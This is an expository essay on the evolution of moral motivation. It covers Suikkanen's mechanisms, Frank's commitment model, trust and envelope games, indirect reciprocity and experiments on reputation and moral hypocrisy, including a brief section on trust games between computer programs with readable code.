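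Biologists use three criteria to predict which of several possible mechanisms will evolve. Suikkanen takes them from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who illustrate them with marine bacteria that have to avoid oxygen. A bacterium might detect oxygen directly, or it might detect depth, since deeper water contains less oxygen. (Some bacteria use the earth's magnetic field to find their way down.)

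- *Availability.* Selection can spread a detector only if some bacteria already have it through mutation.
- *Reliability.* If both detectors work equally well, the depth detector will still mislead a bacterium wherever depth and oxygen don't match.
- *Efficiency.* A reliable detector may fail to spread if it takes too much energy to build and run.

Suikkanen sees no difference between types B and C in availability or efficiency. Both need only a mind with beliefs and desires, and an extra desire uses no extra calories. He thinks type B is more reliable.

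Type C requires an extra desire that is strong enough to overcome resistance. A driver who has scraped her neighbour's car may judge that she ought to own up, but not want to pay or make him angry. A weak desire to do what she ought won't be enough to make her own up. Selection would have to give nearly everyone a desire of this kind that stays strong throughout their lives, although even hunger and lust vary a great deal. Suikkanen, using Sober and Wilson's phrase, calls this "tricky engineering". People would also have to connect the desire with the judgment. Those whose businesses are failing often know the statistics about similar businesses but don't apply them to their own, and a person might similarly keep an unwelcome judgment apart from her wish to do right.

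Type A would be more reliable still, because the motive is part of the judgment. Suikkanen rejects it because he thinks it wasn't available to selection. He agrees with Humeans that besires can't exist, since any belief can occur without any particular desire. He thinks the simple noncognitivist view also fails, because depressed people can keep a judgment and lose the motive. A noncognitivist can reply that they keep a desire that has temporarily stopped motivating them, but that makes the judgment and the motivation separate states, as in type B.

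### How strong the argument is

Type B's advantage over type C is that it has fewer parts that can fail. Suppose a trustee's coherence works nine times in ten, and his extra desire is strong enough and in contact with the judgment nine times in ten. If these are independent, type B produces the motive 90% of the time and type C produces it 81% of the time. Suikkanen adds that two mechanisms are better than one, as with kidneys, so humans may well have both. In this example, however, adding type C doesn't raise the 90%, because the extra desire also depends on coherence, so type C fails whenever type B does. Copp's disposition would be a better backup, since it works without coherence.

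Suikkanen is quick to grant that type B was available. It works only if it is incoherent to judge that one ought to do something without wanting to do it. Many externalists think moral judgments are ordinary beliefs about the world, and see no more incoherence here than in believing that it is raining and not wanting an umbrella. Coherence also varies in strength, as desires do. The owner of the failing business shows how easily people give up coherence when it becomes unpleasant.

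The argument also depends on the premise that acting on one's judgments raised fitness. This is very plausible for plans about food and shelter, where the person who acts on the judgment gets the benefit. It is less secure for cooperation, because a hunter who agrees that he ought to chase the animals, and then slips away to the traps, eats as well as the others and does less work, unless they notice. Suikkanen compares whole populations, so he relies on group selection, which he admits is controversial, though he thinks one can restate the argument in terms of individuals. He also sets moral concepts aside to discuss only general ones such as "ought" and "good". His argument extends to morality if the "ought" in "I ought to store food" has the same power as the "ought" in "I ought to return the deposit".

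Being reliably moved by a judgment is an advantage only when acting on it helps. Let *k* be the probability that a judgment moves the trustee, and *b* the average gain from acting on it. The expected gain from his conscience is *kb*. Selection favours a higher *k* if *b* is positive, as Suikkanen says, but a lower *k* if *b* is negative. In the earlier example *b* was 10*t* − 2, which is negative when fewer than one deposit in five is traceable.

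### When acting morally costs fitness

Suikkanen doesn't discuss what selection would do to each type if *b* stayed negative, so the answer is an inference from his types. Suppose the town's records burn down and almost no deposits can be traced any more.

If the trustees are type C, selection can easily weaken their moral motivation. Suikkanen objected that the extra desire varies in strength from person to person, and selection depends on such variation. Trustees with a weak desire to do what they ought keep more deposits and train more apprentices. After some generations, a typical trustee still knows that the money belongs to the heirs and can explain why, but he is no longer motivated to hand it over, so he keeps it.

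If the trustees are type B, the motive comes from the judgment and a general disposition towards coherence. Selection could weaken the disposition, but a trustee who didn't do what he thought he ought to would also neglect his accounts and his health. Changing the judgments would do him less harm. Trustees who never ask whose money it is will do well, and so will trustees who sincerely believe that unclaimed property belongs to whoever has looked after it. In this town nobody knows that keeping the deposit is wrong or feels a conflict about it.

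The heirs get nothing in either town, but the difference between the towns would matter if someone found a copy of the records. In the type C town, an honest inspector could learn from any trustee what he owed and to whom. In the type B town, she would first have to convince the trustees that the heirs were the owners, though anyone she convinced would be motivated to pay.

This protection for the link between moral knowledge and motivation is weaker than it looks. Suikkanen argues that type C minds were available to our ancestors and lost out because they were less reliable. If reliability becomes a handicap, type C could return, and trustees might come to classify acts with concepts that lack the old power to motivate. Type A ensures only that whoever makes a moral judgment has some motivation, and selection could make that motivation too faint ever to affect what a trustee does.

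Humans may not belong to a single type. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, sees little reason to think that people's moral judgments about their own conduct all motivate in the same way. Stich's two routes would produce such a mixture. Selection could then reduce the motive behind some judgments, distort others, and leave unchanged any that required little sacrifice to act on.

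### If motivating is what moral judgment is for

Some philosophers hope to save a necessary link between judgment and motivation by appealing to evolved functions. A heart is an organ whose function is to pump blood, and it has that function because pumping blood made earlier hearts spread. A diseased heart that no longer pumps is still a heart. One could likewise hold that a moral judgment is a state whose function is to move people to act on it. On this view the unmoved trustee does make a moral judgment, but a defective one. This fits many people's intuitions about amoralists better than simple internalism does, and it still explains why a person whose judgments never move him seems to have something wrong with him.

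It doesn't show that moral judgment will go on motivating humans, though. A trait can have a function and still be lost, as eyes have been in fish that live in dark caves. A trait can also have a function that it rarely performs. Most sperm, for example, never fertilise an egg.

Now suppose that the type C town has gone many generations without anyone acting on a moral judgment. If a trait's function depends on its original history, the function of these judgments is still to motivate, and everyone in town is defective. If it depends on why the trait has persisted recently, their function is now to help trustees advise clients and predict who will be angry. They would then no longer count as moral judgments by this definition. A population therefore couldn't go on making moral judgments that never motivate, but only because the definition reclassifies the trustees' state of mind.

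Campbell's functional account in *Breakdown of Morality* (2012) makes the motive fragile in another way. He treats moral judgment as a commitment strategy, like a contract in which an addict agrees to give money to an organisation she despises if anyone catches her using drugs. Both work by making a person feel less free to change course. The addict understands her contract, but Campbell thinks moral judgment works partly by turning people's attention away from their own motives and values, so understanding the strategy undermines it. If he is right, moral motivation could weaken without any selection, as people learned where it came from. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who accept an explanation like Joyce's return fewer lost wallets.

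## Models in which a conscience pays because others can detect it

Campbell's addict signs a contract because she doesn't trust herself, but people also make commitments because others don't trust them. Suppose an owner has 10 coins that she can't put to use, and a trustee knows how to turn them into 20. If she hands them over, he can keep all 20, or he can send back 12 and keep 8. A selfish trustee would keep everything, so an owner who foresees this hands over nothing. She ends up with 10 coins instead of 12, and he gets nothing instead of 8.

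Economists call this a trust game. The trustee would promise to send back 12, but the promise is worthless because he will gain by breaking it once he has the money. He has a commitment problem, meaning he would be better off if he could bind himself now to act against his interests later.

Prospect magazine retells a case from Thomas Schelling in which a kidnapper would like to free his victim, but she could then go to the police. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her because she would lose nothing by breaking the promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to some terrible crime of her own, so that each could denounce the other, though few victims have such a crime to confess.

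The economist Robert Frank thought that emotions could serve the same purpose as the confession. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank 1987) begins with blushing. A blush may give away a lie, which is embarrassing, but where people need trust, a reputation as a blusher can be a great advantage. In the trust game, once a trustee who couldn't bear to rob the owner has the money, his conscience leaves him with 12 fewer coins. But if the owner can see that he has a conscience, she hands the money over and he ends up with 8 coins, while a trustee she distrusts gets none.

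Frank developed the idea in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. According to Collins's *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), Frank held that guilt stops people from cheating when calculation favours it, and that anger makes them punish cheats when they lose more than they gain by punishing.

### Why honest and dishonest agents coexist

Frank's argument needs a population in which some agents are honest and others aren't. In the deposit game, for example, both agents get 4 if both return and 2 if both keep. If only one keeps, he gets 6 and the other gets 0. Suppose a fraction *h* of the agents are honest and the rest are keepers. An honest agent can give up 1 to find out what a potential partner is like and deal only with other honest agents, which leaves him with 4 − 1 = 3. If he doesn't check, he meets an honest partner with probability *h* and gets 4*h* on average.

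Checking is worthwhile if 3 is more than 4*h*, so *h* must be below 75%. Honest agents then deal only with each other and get 3, while keepers are left with each other and get 2, so honesty spreads. Above 75%, honest agents stop checking and agents meet at random. Keepers then get 2 more than honest agents, as before, so keeping spreads. The population therefore settles at about 75% honest.

| Cost of checking | Honest agent's payoff if he checks | Share of honest agents |
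|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| 2 or more | 2 or less | No level that checking can sustain |

If checking costs 2, an honest agent who checks gets no more than keepers get from one another, so his honesty gains him nothing. He can refuse to trust anybody, but then he does only as well as the keepers.

The share of keepers equals the cost of checking divided by 4, so it doesn't depend on the 6 that a keeper gets by cheating. If a keeper got 60 instead, keepers would spread much faster whenever honest agents stopped checking, but honest agents would start checking again at the same share of keepers. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about people who pass themselves off as something they aren't. If targets check some of the time, how often impostors try and how often they succeed depend on how much the targets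 care and on the cost of checking, not on how badly the impostors want to pass.

That result assumes a fixed cost of checking, which may be unrealistic. Keepers who stand to gain 60 have more reason to improve their disguises, and better disguises raise that cost. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that one side could win the arms race between detecting cheats and deceiving people.

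Frank's 1987 article also contains a version in which checking is unreliable, which 鵜野 (2021) works through in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of the article. Every agent gives off a signal, such as a mixture of voice, expression and posture. Honest agents score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, and keepers score between 0 and 4, with an average of 2. An agent who scores above 4 must be honest, but a score between 1 and 4 is ambiguous. For example, an agent who scores 3 has a 44% chance of being honest if 30% of the population are honest, and an 81% chance if 70% are.

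Agents pair off with others who have similar scores. A few honest agents can spread in a population of keepers because about one in seven honest agents scores above 4 and can safely deal with others who do. Keepers can also spread in an honest population, because hardly anyone there checks. In 鵜野's example, checking costs the equivalent of 0.5 in the deposit game, and the population settles where between 48% and 62% of agents are honest. If checks were reliable and cost the same, 87.5% would be honest, so the unreliable signal reduces honesty far more than the cost of checking does.

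### Commitment or repetition

Most models of the evolution of cooperation use prisoner's dilemmas in which agents meet repeatedly, or in which relatives or similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021), Akdeniz and van Veelen think researchers have been studying the wrong game. Van Veelen summarises their reasons in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (2021), a post for Cambridge University Press. They think a good theory should explain why humans cooperate so much and why other species don't. But bands of hunter-gatherers aren't structured very differently from groups of other primates, and many animals meet the same neighbours repeatedly.

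Van Veelen's other reason is that people don't play trust games as if they were applying habits that evolved for prisoner's dilemmas. The same goes for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Rejecting a low offer always costs the person who rejects it. But if others can tell in advance that she would reject it, they will make her a better one.

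Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that humans are different because they make a living by planning ahead together. Someone has to invest first and rely on the others to do their part later, so commitment problems arise constantly. This plausibly explains why humans would need consciences more than chimpanzees do. It is less convincing as an argument against repeated interaction as the explanation, because humans can also tell others who cheated them. A human who cheats one partner may therefore lose many others, so repeated interaction could deter cheating more in humans than in chimpanzees.

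### Refusing to look

We trust a colleague who immediately agrees to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how many pages it has. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) explain this with a model they call the envelope game. In each round, a trustee receives a sealed envelope that contains the amount he could gain by cheating. He decides whether to open it, and then whether to cheat. The owner sees both choices and decides whether to keep dealing with him. If she does, there is another round with probability *w*.

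Let *a* be what the trustee earns from a round of honesty. An honest relationship is then worth *a*/(1 − *w*) to him in total. Cheating gains him a small amount *c*ₗ with probability *p*, and a large amount *c*ₕ otherwise. Suppose the owner leaves any trustee who opens an envelope. If he opens one, he will lose her anyway, so he might as well cheat, whatever the envelope contains. On average he gains *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ by doing so. Being honest without looking is therefore an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, if

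*pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*).

If the owner reacts only to actual cheating, the trustee can open every envelope and cheat when the gain is large enough. He will be honest every time only if the value of the relationship, *a*/(1 − *w*), is at least the largest temptation, *c*ₕ. So refusing to look matters when that value lies between the average temptation and the largest one.

Suppose the trustee earns 2 a year and the relationship continues each year with probability 0.8, so it is worth 2/0.2 = 10 to him. Cheating would usually gain him 4, but one year in ten it would gain him 30, for an average of 6.6. Since this is less than 10, a trustee who never looks at what he could gain that year does better to stay honest. A trustee who looks will cheat when he finds 30. If the owner gains 1 from an honest year and loses 20 when he cheats, the trustee who looks costs her 1.1 a year on average,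 so she would be better off with no trustee.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful strategies became more common. Some populations ended up with trustees who never looked, and others with honest trustees, only some of whom looked. In the remaining populations, trustees always cheated and owners nearly always left. This last outcome is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs are, so trust may never evolve, even though being trusted has advantages.

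Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, show that the trustee and the owner don't need to meet again. In their version, the owner sees whether he has opened the envelope and decides whether to deal with him before he acts. Sometimes honesty is in his interest anyway, because *c*ₗ is now less than *a*. The owner gains *b* if he is honest and gets a negative payoff *d*ₕ if he cheats when the temptation is large. He will be honest without looking if

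(*c*ₕ − *a*)/(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ) ≤ *p* < −*d*ₕ/(*b* − *d*ₕ).

For example, suppose honesty is worth 4 to both the truster and the trustee, and cheating would gain the trustee either 2 or 12. If he cheats when the temptation is 12, the truster loses 36. She will then deal only with a trustee who doesn't look at the size of the temptation, provided that *p*, the probability that it is small, is at least 0.8 and below 0.9. If *p* is above that range, she will also accept a trustee who looks, because he so seldom cheats. If *p* is below it, she won't deal with either, because even a trustee who hasn't looked expects to gain by cheating.

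The trustee who doesn't look at the temptation makes no sacrifice on average by being honest. He needs only an aversion to looking, because honesty is in his self-interest as long as he doesn't look. His honesty is therefore easier to explain than a conscience that can resist a known temptation, but it is also less like such a conscience.

The envelope could also contain the chance that anyone will find out. Hoffman and colleagues think people may have evolved, or learned, not to consider whether anyone is watching, so that others can rely on them when nobody is. A trustee with this habit would return an untraceable deposit without asking himself whether he could keep it, as would McDowell's virtuous trustee, who doesn't see the money as an opportunity. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet at once than of someone who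 hesitated. Kant's trustee, however, has already opened the envelope, since he knows that nobody can trace the deposit and that his family badly needs it.

The two theories rely on different limits to deception. Frank assumes that someone who shows a conscience today can't cheat tomorrow, but critics object that people could evolve to be sincere today and cheat tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues assume that people can't weigh the downsides while appearing not to. They think this is more realistic, because people who deliberate take longer and ask revealing questions. But they accept that nobody has ruled out that we could learn to display love, for example, while quietly attending to its downsides.

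### How well people detect cooperators

In *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*, Frank describes a test that resembles the deposit case. He asks readers whether they can think of anyone outside their family who would certainly return an envelope of cash they had lost with their name and address on it. Most people can, and they usually name an old friend. They have never seen the friend in that situation, so Frank concludes that they believe they can judge character. The test shows that people are confident in these judgments but does not show how often they are right.

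Experiments provide better evidence on whether people can detect cooperators. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined six studies in which students talked for 10 to 30 minutes, played a prisoner's dilemma for money and predicted what their partners would do. The students knew about the game while they talked, so those who meant to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. Across nearly 1,400 predictions, the odds that a student predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). One of the six studies found no ability to predict partners' choices. Students also expected more cooperation than they got.

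So people do better than chance, but perhaps not by enough for honesty to pay. In the trust game, an honest trustee earns 8 when someone trusts him and a dishonest one earns 20, so honesty pays only if owners trust honest trustees more than 2.5 times as often as dishonest ones. Suppose owners trust 80% of the honest trustees. With an odds ratio of 2.19, they would also trust about 65% of the dishonest ones, so they would trust honest trustees only 1.24 times as often. Changing the 80% would not help, because when owners trust honest trustees more often, the ratio of the two probabilities is always smaller than the odds ratio, which is already below 2.5. Even the top of the confidence interval would be enough only if owners trusted fairly few people.

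Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found much the same problem in their experiments. The title refers to an idea from biology that altruists could prosper if they could recognise each other by a visible mark, such as a green beard. Subjects predicted one another's choices better than chance, but selfish subjects still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperated if they expected their partners to. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that evolution would favour the selfish. Frank's reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), restated his rule that a theory may credit people with unselfish tastes only if those tastes plausibly don't hold them back in competition. The earnings in these experiments count against him by that rule.

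The game theorist Ken Binmore is more dismissive. In *Why Cooperate* (2006), he writes of a weary sense of déjà vu whenever someone revives the claim that people reliably signal their dispositions through involuntary expressions. He traces the claim to Gauthier and Frank.

These results may underestimate what people can do outside the laboratory. People learn much less about a stranger in half an hour than about a friend in twenty years, and an owner about to hand over her savings will look more closely than a student playing for a few dollars. Sparks and colleagues suggest that people predict better in smaller groups, and report that predictions seem less accurate when people judge from video or don't expect a game. But people also know what a friend has done in the past, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra accuracy comes from seeing his motives.

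### Agents that others can read, copy or edit

Frank's agents have to judge each other by faces and voices. Suppose instead that the trustees are computer programs whose code anyone can read before dealing with them. If reading the code costs 0.1 and is completely reliable, the simple version of Frank's model predicts a population that is 97.5% honest.

Readable code also makes a new kind of commitment possible. A program for the deposit game could read the other program's code, return the property if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise keep it. When two copies meet, both return the property and get 4 each. If one designer substitutes a different program, the remaining copy will keep the property, so the substitute gets 2 at most. Neither designer gains by switching, even though the programs meet only once. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

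The code has to match exactly, so two honest programs that differ by a comma would keep each other's property. A more flexible program would look for a proof that the other will return the property, and return it only if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs, with enough time to search, both find the proof and return the property, rather than waiting for each other forever as one might expect.

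A conscience can lose this advantage if dishonest agents can easily imitate honest ones. A blush is informative because few people can blush at will, but a dishonest program can print anything that an honest one prints. Its designer can also show customers the honest program's code while running a different program. Customers then need to verify which program is running, and if that costs them 2 or more in the deposit game, being able to read the code doesn't help them.

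Even a perfect inspection can fail to protect the investor in a trust game, because the program can be edited between the investment and the repayment. The owner of 10 coins inspects a program at noon, sees that it will send back 12, and hands over her coins. At one o'clock the designer deletes the instruction, and the program keeps all 20. A human conscience works as a commitment partly because its bearer can't temporarily switch it off. The owner of the coins would have to make sure before investing that nobody could edit the program, since an inspection at the moment of repayment would come too late for her to withdraw. Otherwise she is relying on the designer's conscience, which she can't inspect.

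The envelope game changes in a similar way when the trustee is a program. A complete log of the program's activity could prove that it never opened the envelope, which no human trustee could prove about his own thoughts. But the designer could let another copy of the program open it, then edit the first copy if the temptation turned out to be large.

### The motive gains, whether or not the belief is true

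An owner wants to see some trait in a trustee that will make the trustee return the money, and either guilt or a fear of ghosts will do. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* separates Frank's formal model, which deals with behaviour and fitness, from an explanation that deals with emotions and the visible marks that accompany them. In the formal model, an honest agent is one that doesn't cheat, whatever its reason. The theory explains anger as easily as guilt. A man whose neighbours can see that he would ruin himself to avenge an insult may receive fewer insults, even if revenge is wrong.

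Moral belief helps if it produces the motive. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* argues that experiencing norms as demands imposed on everyone from outside commits people to them, which helps cooperators find each other. If that is right, a trustee who believes that keeping other people's deposits is wrong for everybody may be a better partner than one who merely dislikes doing it. The belief would work just as well if it were false. In Suikkanen's terms, visible honesty would support moral judgment in type B minds, where the judgment can produce the motive on its own. In type C minds it would also support the separate desire to do what one ought to do.

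The benefits of being trusted can even discourage people from finding out what is right. Hoffman and colleagues apply their model to taboos, such as the one against selling a child. People think badly of anyone who considers such a trade, even if he rejects it, and they judge him more harshly the longer he thinks about it. This protects children, but it would also penalise someone who wanted to know whether a taboo was justified. Hoffman and colleagues cite the ban on euthanasia as a policy whose supporters gain trust by refusing to weigh its harms, which fall on the rest of society.

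Owners may also prefer trustees with *de re* motives, such as loyalty to their clients, to trustees who want to do whatever is right. A thief would choose the loyal trustee, and an honest client might too, because it is easier to predict what a loyal trustee will do.

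## Selection for appearing moral

An owner who can't tell from a trustee's face whether he has a conscience can still ask other people how the trustee has treated them. If a good reputation brings a trustee business, selection will favour whatever traits maintain that reputation. A conscience would do that, but so might a habit of behaving well only in front of people who are likely to tell others.

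### Helping those who help others

In direct reciprocity, one person helps another, who later returns the favour. In indirect reciprocity, the favour comes back from somebody else who has heard about it. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models indirect reciprocity with agents who meet at random and almost never meet the same partner twice. In each meeting, one agent can give up an amount *c* of its own payoff so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. Helping raises the agent's score by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. In one simulation, 100 agents had about 2.5 meetings each per generation. The strategy that took over was to help anyone with a score of zero or higher and refuse anyone who had refused more often than they had helped.

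Let *q* be the probability that an agent knows the record of the person who needs help. Nowak and Sigmund showed that cooperation can be stable only if

*q* > *c*/*b*.

An agent who refuses to help avoids a loss of *c*. The next time he needs help, there is a probability *q* that the other person knows about his refusal and turns him away, so he loses *qb* on average, where *b* is the benefit of being helped. Refusing leaves him worse off if *qb* is greater than *c*. In the deposit game, the holder loses 2 by returning the property and the owner gains 4, so refusing leaves the holder worse off only if people know each other's records more than half the time.

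Agents must also interact often enough for a bad reputation to affect how others treat them. The average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). In the deposit game, this threshold is 3 rounds if everyone knows everyone's record, 5 if *q* is 0.75, and 11 if *q* is 0.6.

Reputation therefore supports cooperation better in small groups than in large ones. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time with 20 agents, 47% with 50, and 18% with 100.

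Indirect reciprocity rewards people for judging others as well as for helping them. In a population where all agents help only those with good records, an agent who helps everyone does just as well, so such agents can become common by chance. Agents who never help then exploit them and spread, until agents who help selectively drive the non-helpers out again.

### Helping only when it counts

An agent might also help only when others will hear about it. Suppose a share *q* of all acts become known, people help anyone they haven't heard bad news about, and one agent can always tell which of his acts will become known. In the deposit game, an agent who always helps gets an average of 4 − 2 = 2 from one occasion to help and one to receive help. An agent who never helps gets 4(1 − *q*), because others help him only if his refusal stayed hidden. The selective agent always receives help but gives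 it only a share *q* of the time, so he gets 4 − 2*q*.

| Share of acts that become known | Always helps | Never helps | Helps only when others will know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The selective agent does best whenever some acts stay hidden. He does well even when *q* is below 0.5, where always helping isn't worthwhile. But part of his gain comes from people who help in secret, and they become rarer as selective agents multiply. If everyone is selective and *q* is 0.6, each gets 1.2, compared with 2 if everyone always helps.

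In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, agents that could take their own scores into account similarly stopped helping once their reputations were good enough. When every agent knew every score, the most common strategy was to help people with good records until one's own score reached 1. When only a few onlookers saw each act, the most common strategy was to keep helping until one's own score reached 4, because many good deeds went unnoticed.

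### What limits the selective agent

Real agents can't be sure which of their acts will stay hidden. Suppose a trustee thinks there is a probability *r* that people will find out he kept a deposit, and that he would then lose *L*. He gains 2 − *rL* on average by keeping it, so he should keep it only if *r* is below 2/*L*. If he would lose a single favour worth 4, he should keep the deposit only if discovery is less likely than not. But gossip can make the loss much larger. If the news reaches ten people who would each have done him such a favour, he loses 40, so he needs to be more than 95% sure that no one will find out. A trustee who feels that sure but is right only 90% of the time loses 2 on average each time he keeps a deposit.

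Checking also takes effort. If one deposit in twenty is safe to keep, spotting it saves the trustee an average of only 0.1 per deposit, so he might do better not to check. Hoffman and colleagues describe a similar idea, the "social heuristics hypothesis", which holds that people adopt rules such as "always cooperate" because deliberation is tiring and cooperation usually benefits them, and then follow these rules in laboratory games where it doesn't. *Predictable and predictive emotions* describes a related argument that selection may have favoured people who cooperated even when a meeting looked like the only one, because our ancestors could seldom rule out meeting someone again.

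Gossip can also make honesty less profitable. A trustee gains little from honesty if a false rumour is as likely to ruin him as stealing would be. In their 2005 review, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund note that people can spread false rumours through gossip, and that mistakes about who did what can undermine cooperation if each person keeps a private record of what others have done.

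### What people do when others can see

*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with a California electricity company that wanted to prevent blackouts. Volunteers would let the company turn down their air conditioners when demand was very high, a small inconvenience that benefited everyone on the grid. The researchers sent leaflets to 1,408 residents and put sign-up sheets in shared areas. When the sheets asked for a name and flat number, 8.8% of residents signed up, compared with 3.0% when they asked for a code that neighbours couldn't identify. By comparison, a $25 payment raised the rate by about 0.9 percentage points.

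The effect was largest among people who had the most reason to care what their neighbours thought. Among owners, using names raised the rate from 2.4% to 9.9%, but among renters, who move more often, only from 4.5% to 5.9%. Using names also had a larger effect in blocks of flats, where neighbours meet more, than in houses. Another 1,005 residents received leaflets that didn't present the scheme as a public good, and using names seemed to have much less effect on them, though that difference could be due to chance.

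This is good evidence that reputation affects conduct outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a resident who signs her name may want both to prevent blackouts and to look public-spirited. More than nine in ten residents didn't sign up even when their neighbours could see who had.

Laboratory games give similar results. Nowak and Sigmund's review reports that many players more than double their giving if they know that others will hear about it. Some players give even when nobody will hear, and Nowak and Sigmund infer that selfish interests can't motivate them. But people following a rule of thumb learned in a world full of gossip would give in the same way. It is also unclear whether generosity pays in these games. In one experiment, players who gave more ended up with slightly less money. In another, frequent givers often earned more, but only after about a dozen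 rounds.

Being watched may do little unless the watcher can reward or punish. Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt (2019), in *When a Nudge Backfires*, gave one player and a charity 10 euros each and let the player give money to the charity or take money from it. Players gave more and took less than unwatched players if the person watching could then pay them a reward. If the watcher could do nothing, their average behaviour did not improve, and in a larger online experiment they behaved significantly worse. Drawing players' attention to what people normally do in that situation solved this problem. These results suggest that players responded more to the possible reward than to being watched.

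### Appearing fair

In 1997, Daniel Batson and colleagues published a study of what they called moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral. They asked participants to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win a prize, and the other was dull. Participants could flip a coin in private to decide, and many did. Most of those who flipped it still gave themselves the better task, whereas a fair coin would have given it to about half of them.

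Some participants must have ignored the coin flip or reinterpreted it. Nobody was watching, so perhaps they wanted to look fair to themselves. But the result also fits ordinary weakness of will, in which a person flips sincerely, loses, and can't bring herself to accept the outcome. On that reading, she has some moral motivation, but it fails when she sees what she would have to give up.

People may also try to appear uncalculating. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea behind the envelope game, that people who help without looking at the cost earn more trust. In one experiment, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what helping someone would cost before they decided. In another, the researchers measured how long participants thought about the cost. A second player then decided how much money to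 entrust to them. Participants were more likely to help without calculating when that player could see how they had decided. Those who did so were entrusted with more money and returned more of it.

People who helped without calculating were more trustworthy, as the model implies. But some of them chose not to look at the cost because somebody was watching, so that choice was itself calculated.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one central result from each of 26 papers, and 14 held up. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not, although the new study had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. Jordan and colleagues' other results may still be sound. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal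 costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, recruited 1,306 pairs of players per experiment. They again found that not checking the cost of helping signalled trustworthiness, but their evidence that observers trusted such helpers more was mixed. If observers barely reward people for not checking the cost, selection is unlikely to favour the habit much.

Condemning others is another way to look good. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues found that people think well of someone who condemns a wrong, and that the condemnation convinces them of his good conduct more than his own claim to behave well does. They also judge him more harshly if he turns out to do the same thing. In an example about illegal music downloads, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought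 worse of a character who condemned downloading and did it anyway than of one who falsely denied doing it. But if he condemned it and admitted that he sometimes did it, they thought him no worse than a downloader who kept quiet.

So participants seem to have objected to the deception, not to the gap between judgment and conduct. An ethicist who says that eating meat is wrong but admits that she eats it therefore risks little. A trustee who gives speeches against theft while stealing gains more trust than a thief who says nothing, but he also raises *L*, his loss if he is exposed.

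### Real concern or skilled pretence

Dan Sperber and Nicolas Baumard argue that genuine moral concern is the most efficient way to keep a good reputation. A person who behaves well only for the sake of his reputation has to keep track of his audience. He will eventually misjudge it, and a single mistake can lose him more than he gained over many years. Someone who cares about fairness avoids this risk. Selection for a good reputation would then produce people who aren't thinking about their reputations. Hoffman and colleagues also think authentic altruism is possible, but their reason is that the trust it wins can outweigh its risks, even though a few altruists will die as martyrs.

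Others think that selection favours pretence. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that liars may give themselves away through nervousness or the strain of keeping a story straight. Selection might therefore favour people who hide the truth from themselves, because this makes it easier to hide it from others. The psychologist Robert Kurzban thinks of the mind as many systems that don't share all their information. On his view, the systems that produce a person's explanations of his conduct may have no access to the real causes, so he can be a hypocrite without consciously lying.

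The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that our ancestors became more intelligent mostly by learning to pretend to serve the whole group while they conspired with allies to get ahead. He also thinks that the strongest selection has usually come from competition that people consider bad, such as war in farming societies, and that good conduct tends to become a cover for it. He offers little evidence for this broad sketch. One of his readers asked why psychopaths are so rare if bad traits are more adaptive. Hanson could answer that typical psychopaths, unlike skilled pretenders, are often too impulsive to keep up a pretence. But then most of his pretenders must behave well most of the time, which makes them harder to tell from people with a real but limited conscience.

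The two sides can accept the same arithmetic but disagree about how often people misjudge whether they will be caught, and how much harm a mistake does. If mistakes are common and ruinous, selection favors a conscience that works whether or not anyone is watching, but if they are rare or minor, it favors one that depends on who is watching. The two sides therefore make different predictions.

| | If more acts become known | If agents get better at telling which acts will become known |
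|---|---|---|
| **Real concern is cheapest** | Calculating agents make more costly mistakes, and real concern spreads | Real concern loses its advantage and declines |
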